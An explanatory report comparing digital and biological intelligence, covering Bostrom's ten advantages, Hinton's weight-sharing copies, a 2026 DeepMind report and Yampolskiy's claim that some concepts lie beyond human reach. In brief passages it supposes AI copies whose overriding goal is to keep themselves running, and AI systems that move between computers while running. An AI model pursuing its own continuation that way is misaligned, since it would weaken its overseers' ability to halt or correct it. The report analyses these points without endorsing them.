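# Why computers could outpace biological intelligence in speed, memory and concepts beyond human comprehension

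## What is being compared, and what "beyond comprehension" can mean

Digital intelligence means an intelligent system that runs as software on electronic computers. Several writers argue that such systems could surpass the human brain. The best known are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued the case in papers from 2016 on. The argument is that machines can compute faster than brains, can store and recall more, and could reason with concepts no human can grasp. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) gave a reason to care about all three: human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.

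Comparisons of this kind are about as old as the electronic computer. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann compared the speed of nerve cells with that of vacuum tubes, the switches inside the computers of his day. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) recounts that he stressed the huge number of parts the brain keeps working at once, because a computer of the usual design with parts as slow as nerve cells would need eons for what a brain does routinely. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person and could design still better machines. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the computers of the time fell short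 of nervous systems by a factor of a million. The two figures do not conflict, because Good compared single parts and Moravec compared whole systems. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a distinction that later writers kept, between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs fast, and "strong superhumanity", anything beyond that. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) focused on hardware and forecast superhuman AI within the first third of this century. His 2014 book combined these lines of thought.

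### Why the three claims need separate verdicts

Speed alone does not guarantee new concepts, though it is easy to assume that a machine that thinks fast enough must eventually think what people cannot. Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at very high speed is enough to show this. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, and presumably it would not. The example somewhat understates what a fast humanlike mind could do, since a thousand years of human life took Europe from Roman numerals to quantum mechanics.

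The evidence also differs in kind. Speed is a physical quantity. Engineers can time a circuit and physiologists can time a nerve cell, but people disagree about which timings to compare. Memory includes working memory, which is what a mind can hold and use at one moment, and long-term memory, which is what it has stored and can recall later. Storage is easier to measure than recall. I. J. Good thought that nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the 1960s could already store that many. He was impressed instead by how people find the right item in memory.

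Unlike speed and memory, concepts give us nothing to time or count. Calling a concept "beyond human comprehension" means that no human, including anyone not yet born, could understand it, however it was taught.

An advantage on one count might even be a handicap on another. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists processing speed and working memory as separate advantages of machines, both of which grow with more computing power. But it also relays the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people can take in and give out very little information per second, and that this bottleneck forces them to build deep models of the world and layers of abstraction. A machine that can take in and give out far more may not need such abstractions, so it might never form them, or might form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues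 reply that models trained on human data do seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

### How a brain and a computer do their work

A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when its excitation passes a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its fibre. The signal then crosses small junctions, called synapses, to other cells and makes them more or less likely to fire. Learning changes the strength of synapses, so they hold much of what a person remembers. *Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing* puts the human total at about 86 billion neurons, each with up to about 10,000 connections. These figures are approximate, and *On human nanoscale synaptome* explains that counts vary with the method and from one brain to another.

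Each of these units is slow. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives average firing rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second, based on a mix of animal and human data, though a neuron can fire much faster in a burst. The brain gets its power from having many neurons work at once. In an example from Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, when a tennis player returns a ball, signals pass in order from eye to brain to spinal cord to muscle, but a great many cells are active together at each stage. A brain cannot quickly carry out a long chain of serial steps, in which each step has to wait for the one before to finish. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay from 2011, puts the limit for any rapid computation at about a hundred such steps. If a neuron needs around five milliseconds to respond, half a second allows only a hundred responses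 in a row.

A one-gigahertz processor has a clock that ticks a billion times a second, and it can carry out a simple operation, such as an addition, on roughly every tick. The chips that run today's AI also do thousands of these operations in parallel, so the old contrast between a serial computer and a parallel brain is now too simple.

Those chips mostly run artificial neural networks. Each "neuron" in a network is a small calculation that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it.

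A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose someone types a question of twenty words, or about 27 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and processes all 27 in parallel through its layers. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the layers again for the next one. Because the model writes its answer one token at a time, a thousand-token answer needs about a thousand passes, each of which depends on the one before. More hardware can speed up such a system by making each pass faster, which Genewein and colleagues call depth, or by running more of these chains of passes at once, which they call breadth.

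The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, more than the whole of *War and Peace*. The context window roughly corresponds to human working memory, and the parameters to long-term memory, but comparing their sizes can mislead. Bostrom, in a part of his book that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, warns that it would be misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. A person who has five things in mind can usually use all five, but only tests can show whether a model makes equally good use of every page in a full window.

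### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Being better at a task can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a baker, who could bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence roughly match these.

A speed superintelligence, as Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, summarizes the book, does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's own illustration, which Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes at length, is a friend who drops a teacup in front of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed. The cup sinks towards the carpet for several hours, and the fast mind has time to order a replacement, read some scientific papers and take a nap. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so "a little over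 an hour" would be nearer the mark. The nap would have to be short.)

Collective superintelligence depends on the number of intellects and how they are organized. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, define it as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any present system. A large company is loosely similar. It can stock a thousand shops, which no single employee could do, but it is no quicker than one employee at stopping a shoplifter. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates how this differs from greater speed with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would have the answer in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would have it only a little sooner than one.

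*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as a mind at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The everyday comparison is with animals. A dog can sit beside its owner on a station platform every morning for ten years and never learn to use the timetable, and slow thinking is not the reason. Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to measure, since nobody knows what "ten times better" thinking would mean. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, also distinguishes better thinking from fast thinking and copying.

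Speed superintelligence depends only on the claim about speed, and collective superintelligence depends mostly on copying and coordination. Quality superintelligence comes closest to the claim about concepts, but it does not require concepts that people cannot grasp. A machine might be far better than people at making discoveries and still make only discoveries that people can understand, just as a great mathematician finds proofs that colleagues could not have found but can follow.

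### Four senses of "beyond human comprehension"

In this report, a concept is a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another and that helps the receiver solve new problems. Compound interest is a concept because a person who has learned it can work out the cost of a loan they have never seen before. A telephone number is not, because it answers only one question. The definition doesn't require the receiver to be a person, so it leaves open whether some concepts are beyond human comprehension. If one machine could pass a unit of knowledge to another, and the second machine then used it to solve new problems, that knowledge would count as a concept even if no person could understand it.

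"Beyond comprehension" can mean several things, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another. Sometimes it means that something would take too long to follow. If a calculation had a billion lines, a person checking one line a second without sleep would need nearly 32 years to finish, even if each line were no harder than adding two digits.

A limit of span arises when understanding something requires holding too many parts in mind at once. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information. If a patient takes eight medicines and each alters the effect of every other, there are 28 interacting pairs. A doctor can look up any one pair in a minute, but nobody can picture all of them acting together.

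People run into both limits when they work through long proofs. *Concerning the Neural Code* (2018) describes well how they cope. They go through the steps of the argument in haphazard order and slowly arrange them, and only sometimes, after long work, seem to hold the whole argument in mind at once. This description rests on introspection, not an experiment. If it is accurate, people can overcome the limit of span through effort, at least a little.

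A limit of training is one that new words, examples or practice would remove. A tenth-century merchant could not have understood a page of calculus, though many teenagers now learn the subject within a year. Their brains are no better than the merchant's, but they have a notation, a textbook and a teacher, which took other people centuries to prepare.

A concept can also be beyond comprehension in principle, meaning that no human mind could grasp it, whatever the time, tools or teaching. Illustrations have to come from animals, because any concept that readers could understand would not be beyond human comprehension. A dog may live its whole life in a mortgaged house, but no amount of patient teaching will get it to understand what a mortgage is. People disagree about whether anything is as far beyond humans as mortgages are beyond dogs. This question also makes Yampolskiy's argument that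 some concepts are out of human reach interesting, since only a limit in principle amounts to the strong claim.

Speed and memory bear directly on length and span. A machine that checks a billion lines a second finishes the long calculation in one second, and a machine with a large enough working memory could consider the eight medicines together. Bostrom suggests that larger working memories might let machines grasp intuitively what people can work out only by slow calculation. People can still work it out, though, so this is not a limit in principle. Speed also has a less direct effect on training. A fast mind could produce new ideas more quickly than anyone can learn them, so people would fall further behind even if they could learn any one of them.

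The comparison also depends on what tools the humans may use. Good recalls that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggested in 1946 that a colleague might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Paper helps a person keep track of more than they can hold in mind, and a computer also lets them check longer pieces of work. Genewein and colleagues face the same problem in defining superintelligence, because education and technology keep raising what people can do. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. The definition therefore fixes the human side as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

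The four limits can be hard to tell apart. A mathematician who cannot follow a machine's proof may lack the time, the memory span, the background or, if there is such a thing, the right kind of mind. One can test this by allowing more time, breaking the proof into smaller parts and finding a good teacher. If any of these works, the proof was not beyond the mathematician in principle. If they all fail, the limit may still be one of training, because a good way to teach the proof may not exist yet.

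## Bostrom's argument from hardware and copying

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people with other apes. People have achieved vastly more, though he regards the differences in brain volume and wiring as minor. Computers allow much larger changes in size and design, so he expects larger consequences. Because nobody can easily picture a superintelligence, he lists ten advantages that a digital mind could have, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts reproduces the whole list. Bostrom's case does not depend on concepts that people cannot grasp.

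### The five hardware advantages

Bostrom begins by comparing the speed of neurons and microprocessors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. This ratio compares components, so a machine would not necessarily think ten million times as fast. Bostrom argues that slow neurons make the brain bad at long chains of serial steps, which many important algorithms require. He thinks a mind that combined the brain's ability to recognize patterns with a computer's fast serial processing could do many mental tasks far more efficiently.

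Signals also travel slowly between parts of the brain. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. This limits how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way, and the fastest nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in that time. The brain can then be at most a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres.

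Bostrom gives a maximum volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres for an electronic system, which is about the size of a dwarf planet and eighteen orders of magnitude larger than his limit for a biological brain. (The online excerpt prints "6.1×10173" because it has lost its superscripts.) A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across. Light in a vacuum travels 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, so his figure implies signals at about 0.7 of the speed of light, which is realistic for a cable.

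A human brain has a volume of about a litre, far below the limit of 110 litres. But many nerve fibres are much slower than the fastest. If signals travelled at 10 metres a second, the same rule would allow a brain only 5 centimetres across.

Faster components also partly offset the advantage of faster signals, because a signal covers less distance in each clock tick. A machine therefore has to be small to think fast as a single unit. In one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, a signal at 0.7 of the speed of light travels about 10 centimetres. A neuron at its peak rate fires every 5 milliseconds, which is long enough for a fast nerve signal to cross the head. In the planet-sized computer, a 10-millisecond round trip would take 20 million ticks. With such long delays between its distant parts, it might behave more like a society than like one mind.

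The third hardware advantage is the number of components. Skull size and energy supply limit how many neurons a brain can have, and cooling, development time and signal delays may matter too. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw on other warehouses by cable. More components help only if they are well organized. Bostrom notes that the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, which seems to favour size, but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's.

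Bostrom expects machines to have larger working memories than people, and larger long-term memories that they can search faster. He is unsure whether anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime, because people take in information so slowly. If nobody does, extra room would be of little use to a person, and faster intake would matter more.

The last hardware item covers reliability, lifespan and sensors. Neurons are less reliable than transistors, so a brain has to use several cells to encode what one perfect cell could. For example, suppose a cell gives the wrong signal one time in ten. The majority signal from three such cells is wrong about 3 percent of the time, and it takes nine cells to get below one error in a thousand. A digital mind could avoid most of that duplication. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and begin to decline permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors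 do neither. Engineers could also give a machine millions of sensors, or hardware that they can rearrange for each task.

When the book came out in 2014, Bostrom thought the brain still compared well with computers in total computing power. The best supercomputers had only just come within the range of plausible estimates for a brain. His argument was about future hardware, whose ultimate limits are far above those of biology.

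### The five software advantages

Software is easier to edit than a brain. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software simulation of a particular brain. A researcher could add neurons to one area of the simulated cortex, or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happened. If the result was bad, the researcher could restore the saved version. Doing this to a living brain would be far harder.

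Software is also easy to copy. A program can fill all available hardware with exact copies of itself as fast as the machines can load them. People reproduce slowly, and each child is born helpless and without its parents' knowledge.

Copies could also share goals. Large human organizations waste much of their effort because their members want different things, and Bostrom sees no way to prevent this except drugs or genetic selection that made people docile. A "copy clan", his term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the problem. But identical programs have a common goal only if that goal is about the world rather than about the program itself. If each program wanted above all to keep itself running, the copies would have competing aims.

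Digital minds might also share memory by swapping files, whereas people need years of training and mentorship to pass on a skill. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases periodically, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that the minds must store what they know in a common format for this to work. Two machines of different designs could not easily swap complex ideas this way, and neither could the first brain emulations, since each would have the individual wiring of the brain it came from.

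The final advantage on Bostrom's list is new mental modules. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but people find it easier than solving geometry problems because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision that works without conscious effort. Bostrom suggests that an artificial mind could have equally specialized machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy. Such a mind might notice a weak joint in the plans for a bridge as easily as a person notices that a picture is hanging crooked. Of the ten advantages, this one is the most relevant to quality superintelligence, because it would change which problems a mind finds easy.

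### Why copying may matter more than clock rate

The ten-million ratio is the most quoted figure on the list, but copying and shared memory may well be more important. *Superintelligence 5* describes a hypothetical world in which people could be copied cheaply and perfectly, with their skills intact. A hospital that needs a hundred surgeons now has to find a hundred people who have each trained for a decade or more, but if surgeons were programs, it would only need to train one and copy it.

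The same notes also contain an argument for speed. A mind that runs a hundred times faster can do the work of a hundred copies by taking the jobs in turn. The copies would also have to communicate with each other, and they could only share work that divides into parts. So a fast mind should be able to do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well.

In practice, it is much easier to run more copies of a mind than to make each one faster. Processor clocks have run at a few gigahertz since the early 2000s, while the number of chips in use has grown enormously. A faster mind also can't always learn from experience more quickly. A surgeon who must wait three months to find out whether an operation worked can't shorten the wait by thinking faster. But a hundred copies of an AI surgeon could treat a hundred patients, and three months later every copy could learn from all hundred results.

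A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that more minds mostly wouldn't bring more discoveries. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The commenter blamed the way science is organized, saying that scientists can't read, or even notice, most of what their colleagues find. Other readers replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last.

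The commenter's data were not online, so the count deserves little weight, but the two explanations have different implications for machines. If the problem is that scientists cannot absorb each other's work, minds that share memory directly would have a remedy that universities lack. But a million copies would face the same difficulty as a million people if the easy discoveries are gone.

### Hinton's version: copies that pool what they learn

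Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, bases his case mainly on shared learning. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he contrasts "immortal" with "mortal" computation. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made chips, but exactly the same model can run on different machines. Hinton calls the model immortal because, if one machine is destroyed, a stored copy of the weights can run on another.

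Mortal computation would use low-power analog hardware, in which each device learns to exploit the peculiarities of its own circuits, as a brain does. What it learns works only on that device and is lost when the device fails. A newer device can acquire this knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls slow and painful.

Digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn without teaching each other. Suppose two copies start with identical weights, one of which is 0.50. One copy reads French novels and computes that this weight should rise by 0.04. The other reads tax law and computes that it should fall by 0.02. Both apply the average change, +0.01, which brings the weight to 0.51. Once they have done the same for every other weight, they are identical again, and each has learned something from both sources. They then repeat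 the process with the next page. Developers train large models in much this way, with thousands of chips working on different parts of the data.

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a podcast excerpt, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this. Written English carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so a trillion bits would fill about a million long novels. This comparison favors the machines because it counts everything the copies send, and much of that may teach the receiver very little. In a June 2025 lecture, summarized on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said that digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He gave this as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any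 one person.

Hinton used to believe that making digital systems more like brains would make them smarter. In another excerpt from CEOInterviews, he recalls suddenly realizing that these systems had something "much better than our brains".

Copies of a model can share what they learn quickly but not instantaneously, although the sharing is described as instantaneous in the summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second can move that in under three minutes, while a home connection of 100 megabits a second would need nearly two days. Copies in one building can therefore pool their learning far more often than copies scattered around the world.

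Averaging also works only while the copies stay very similar. Two networks that started from different random weights may store the same fact in different places, and averaging them would probably ruin both. Bostrom's condition about common formats applies here too. Systems that differ too much can still learn from recordings of what another system saw and did, but Genewein and colleagues warn that this second-hand experience may not be enough for learning to make decisions. For example, if a doctor gives a drug only to the patients who look most ill, a machine that studies the records may conclude that the drug kills people, because the records don't show how ill the patients looked.

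### What Google DeepMind changed in 2026

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues posted in June 2026 and have since revised, has a table of six advantages of digital intelligence. The table includes about half of Bostrom's list in some form.

| Bostrom's advantage | Nearest entry in the table of Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Speed of components | Internal processing speed |
| Signal speed | None |
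| Number of components | Internal processing speed, through parallel computing |
| Storage | Working memory capacity and memorization |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Sensors under input and output speed, lifespan under substrate independence |
| Editing | None |
| Copying | Lossless replication |
| Shared goals | None |
| Shared memory | High-bandwidth sharing of learning experiences |
| New modules | None |

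Two of the six entries give much more prominence to points that Bostrom mentions in passing or takes for granted. The first is the speed of input and output, on which Bostrom had only a remark about adding sensors. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. The second is substrate independence, the ability of an AI system to move from one computer to another, perhaps even while it is running. It could switch to a more efficient machine or spread its parts over several. The entry on copying also goes further than Bostrom's. Because a copy includes the memory state as well as the code, an operator can back up a system, halt it for any length of time and resume it where it stopped. Genewein and colleagues point out that this would suit a long space voyage.

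The omissions make sense because the table is meant to list properties that grow with computing power. Physics fixes the speed of signals, and adding chips does not make a group of programs agree on a goal. Genewein and colleagues are less committed than Bostrom on goals. They describe one possible future where very similar systems cooperate closely, and another where very different specialists compete in something like a market. They also mention two drawbacks of digital systems. Analog computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world.

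Their main addition to the argument is that the gap should widen. They estimate that each year computing hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go 3 times as far. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to ten. Over a decade at that rate, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold, and each AI system that can run today could have more copies than there are people. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

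These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues give reasons why the number of copies might grow more slowly. More capable models may each need much more computing power, and developers may spend the new capacity on research instead of running models. People would also benefit from faster computers, but they would still read at the same speed.

### What the argument assumes

All ten advantages presuppose that intelligence can run on digital hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance, as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people at almost everything, including science, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, so someone who thinks computers could never be conscious can still accept the argument.

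A more relevant objection is that brains might do something computers can't. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, for instance, suggested that brains use quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny structures within cells. Bostrom found this implausible and set it aside. He also expected that a simulation could leave out most of a neuron's biological detail. How much it can leave out affects how powerful the computer must be. He estimated that simulating each neuron individually would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, whereas Moravec's calculation, based on the retina, gave only 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

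Recent results have made the general objection much harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also cite the use of AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Digital hardware can evidently support the thinking this work requires, though these results don't settle whether it can support wisdom or social skill.

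The argument also assumes that better components make for better thinking, which is harder to defend. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. There may also be limits that neither can overcome. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes Neil Lawrence's argument that uncertainty in predictions builds up so quickly that, beyond some point, more computing power doesn't help. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, for example, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and ten million times more precisely by about 46.

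*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* replies that even if there is a limit, people may be nowhere near it. It cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. These "superforecasters" predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days ahead. This shows that most people fall well short of what is possible. But the superforecasters had ordinary human brains and owed much of their success to technique, so we can infer little from the result about what faster or more numerous components would add.

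Expertise also depends on feedback. The same work reviews research which found that weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they soon learn whether they were right, while stock brokers and court judges, who get much poorer feedback, do not improve in the same way. A faster brain would not give a judge better feedback. Copies that pooled their experience could help in fields where feedback is merely slow or rare, because together they would collect more of it. They would help much less with long-range political forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found after fifteen years of study that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

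## Yampolskiy's argument that some concepts are out of human reach

A mind with all ten of Bostrom's advantages might still have only thoughts that people could follow, given enough time. Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that some concepts are out of human reach. His explicit argument about tasks that no human can learn came in a 2021 paper, though people usually trace the claim to his book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016). (The book came out in June 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, so it is cited under both years.) The relevant part of the book is its second chapter, on the space of possible minds. The chapter's main headings match those of his earlier essay *The Universe of Minds* (2014), which argues that some minds are too large for people to understand.

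### Minds with too many states

Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program. A program is a string of zeros and ones, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. There are infinitely many possible minds, because anyone could copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change that number to N + 1. Each mind is finite, but there is no largest one. A mind's state is the complete arrangement of everything in it at one moment. A human mind has only a finite number of states, so some possible minds have far more states than any human mind.

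The last step uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a pigeonhole. A human mind has too few states to match each state of the larger mind with a different one of its own. Yampolskiy concludes that no human could fully understand such a mind.

This is true only if "fully understand" means something like "hold a complete copy of". If a mind were identical to yours except for a favourite number with a billion billion digits, you could never take in the number, so by this argument you could never fully understand that mind, although nothing about it would be strange to you. Nor could you fully understand a blank hard drive with more storage than a brain. The argument therefore establishes a limit on how much a mind can take in. The same essay also has a looser test, under which one mind understands how another functions if it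 can predict the other's output with high accuracy. By that test, a smaller mind could easily understand a larger one that behaved in a regular way.

*Artificial Fun* (2016) builds on this work and concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. This doesn't follow, because "most" has no meaning in an infinite collection until someone specifies how to count. Yampolskiy also generates an endless series of minds by adding a delay after each step of computation: one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on. Almost all of these minds are slower than a person, so the series could be used to argue that most minds are less intelligent than ours.

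Two conference papers from 2015 reuse material from the book. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists machine advantages much like Bostrom's and adds the ability to sense source code directly, as people sense light. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* illustrates the problem of self-understanding with a squirrel that cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Yampolskiy thinks machines might well have this problem too. A system that used all its memory to model itself would have none left to record what it found.

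### The argument that humans are not general

Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), an earlier version of which was *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), distinguishes human-level AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), terms that people often use interchangeably. The 2021 paper opens with a joke about a company that invites you to try its new "human-level" AI. The system fails to multiply 317 by 913 and can't memorize your phone number, and the company explains that most people can't do these things either.

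Yampolskiy argues that humans are not general agents, because a general agent must be able to learn anything that any other agent can learn, and there are tasks that some other agent could learn but no human can. He thinks people overlook this because they test intelligence only on tasks that humans can do. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who observes that it would be pointless to include tasks that humans can't do in an intelligence test.

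From this Yampolskiy derives an ordering:

human-level AI ≤ AGI = superintelligence

Yampolskiy argues that an AGI can learn everything a person can, so human-level AI cannot exceed it. He also argues that an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, and so treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. In his view, this settles a long debate about whether AI would pass from human level to superintelligence slowly or suddenly, because the jump must be sudden "from definitions".

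Definitions can't settle that, however. If a laboratory built a human-level machine and then needed twenty years to make one that is general in Yampolskiy's sense, the ordering would still hold even though progress had been slow.

The argument is valid, but its first premise sets a very high standard for generality. By that standard, a machine that could learn all of science but could not learn to echolocate as well as a bat would not count as general. Yampolskiy quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in support, but LeCun concludes that all intelligence is specialized and that AGI does not exist. The No Free Lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results, seem to favour LeCun's view. They show that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

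Yampolskiy replies that an AI could contain many algorithms and choose among them, but the no free lunch theorems would still apply, because the rule for choosing is part of the AI's method. Chollet's better answer is that the theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and our universe doesn't. For example, nobody needs to predict the next word in a book of random letters. This answer defends the possibility of a very general machine, but it also defends much of the generality of human intelligence.

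In the second premise, Yampolskiy uses "no human can learn" to mean that people without computers can't learn a task *efficiently*. He suggests identifying such tasks by estimating how fast an average person could learn one and showing that even a lifespan of 120 years would be too short, while a computer would need only seconds. A task could qualify just by having too many simple steps to learn in a lifetime.

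His other papers also suggest that he means a practical limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, appeals to the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, a Turing machine being a simple idealized computer. Yampolskiy says that this makes human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program at all. If so, a sufficiently patient person could carry out any computation that an AGI could. (The person might not understand it, of course. A clerk can follow the steps of a program without knowing what it is for.)

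The 2017 paper also undermines the usual comparison with animals. In 2021 Yampolskiy gives chess as an example of something that animals can't learn, but four years earlier he thought it "entirely possible" that a dog could learn to play a decent game if someone had thousands of years to train it. He pointed out that some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities, so brain structures may be more flexible than they look. This is speculative, as he admits. But if he was right, even chess is beyond dogs only because of length or training, and we have less reason to expect that any concept is beyond humans in principle.

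### What kinds of limit the examples involve

The 2021 paper supports its argument with varied examples, of which LeCun's is the most elaborate. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and the brain's visual areas have mostly local connections, which suits them to an orderly image. LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve and inserting a device that rearranges the fibres' signals in a random but fixed order. He is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy.

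This is a limit of perception, which is not one of the four senses of "beyond comprehension". A person with this device would have trouble seeing but could easily understand why, and could even understand the cure. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a computer could record the shuffled signals, find which fibres tend to be active together, and use this to put the signals back in order.

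Most of the other examples are similar.

| Task | Main human limit | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing through a shuffled optic nerve | Perception | A computer that restores the order |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head | Span | Pencil and paper |
| Picturing four-dimensional space | Perception | Algebra |
| Finding the longest route through a set of cities | Training | A simple rule |
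| Telling sex and age from a photograph of the retina | Perception or training | Perhaps practice with labelled photographs |
| Working out a password from the sound of typing | Perception | A microphone and a program |

Four-dimensional space is a good test because people can't picture it. A square has four corners and a cube has eight. Each further dimension doubles the number, so we can work out that a four-dimensional cube has sixteen, even though we can't imagine one. Students learn to calculate distances, angles and volumes in four dimensions in much the same way. They can use what they learn on new problems, so they have the concept by the definition in this report.

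Chollet gives the example of finding the longest route. People are good at finding a short route that visits every city on a map, but when asked for the longest one, they do worse than a very simple rule, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited city. Human intuition falls short here, but one sentence is enough to teach people the rule.

The retina example is harder to classify. Yampolskiy cites Poplin and colleagues (2018), whose program predicts a person's sex, age and smoking status from an image of the back of the eye. People already have the concepts of sex and age, but they don't know which details in the image reveal them. If those details are, for example, the width and branching of certain blood vessels, doctors could probably learn to look for them. But if the program combines thousands of faint differences, a doctor might never learn to do it by eye, and this would be a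 limit of span. To find out, researchers would have to analyse the program and try to teach people its method.

None of these tasks clearly involves a limit in principle. Yampolskiy predicts that AGI will go further and discover laws of physics "far above our understanding", but people's poor mental arithmetic is little evidence for that.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, compile a longer list of human limits, which they want to build into a machine to keep it safe. They estimate that people can hold only about seven things in working memory, and say that people need up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. People also choose more slowly when there are many options. By Hick's law, each extra bit of information in a choice adds a fixed amount of time, so choosing among eight equally likely buttons (three bits) takes two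 of these increments longer than choosing between two (one bit). The list also covers systematic errors of judgment, such as underestimating how long a project will take.

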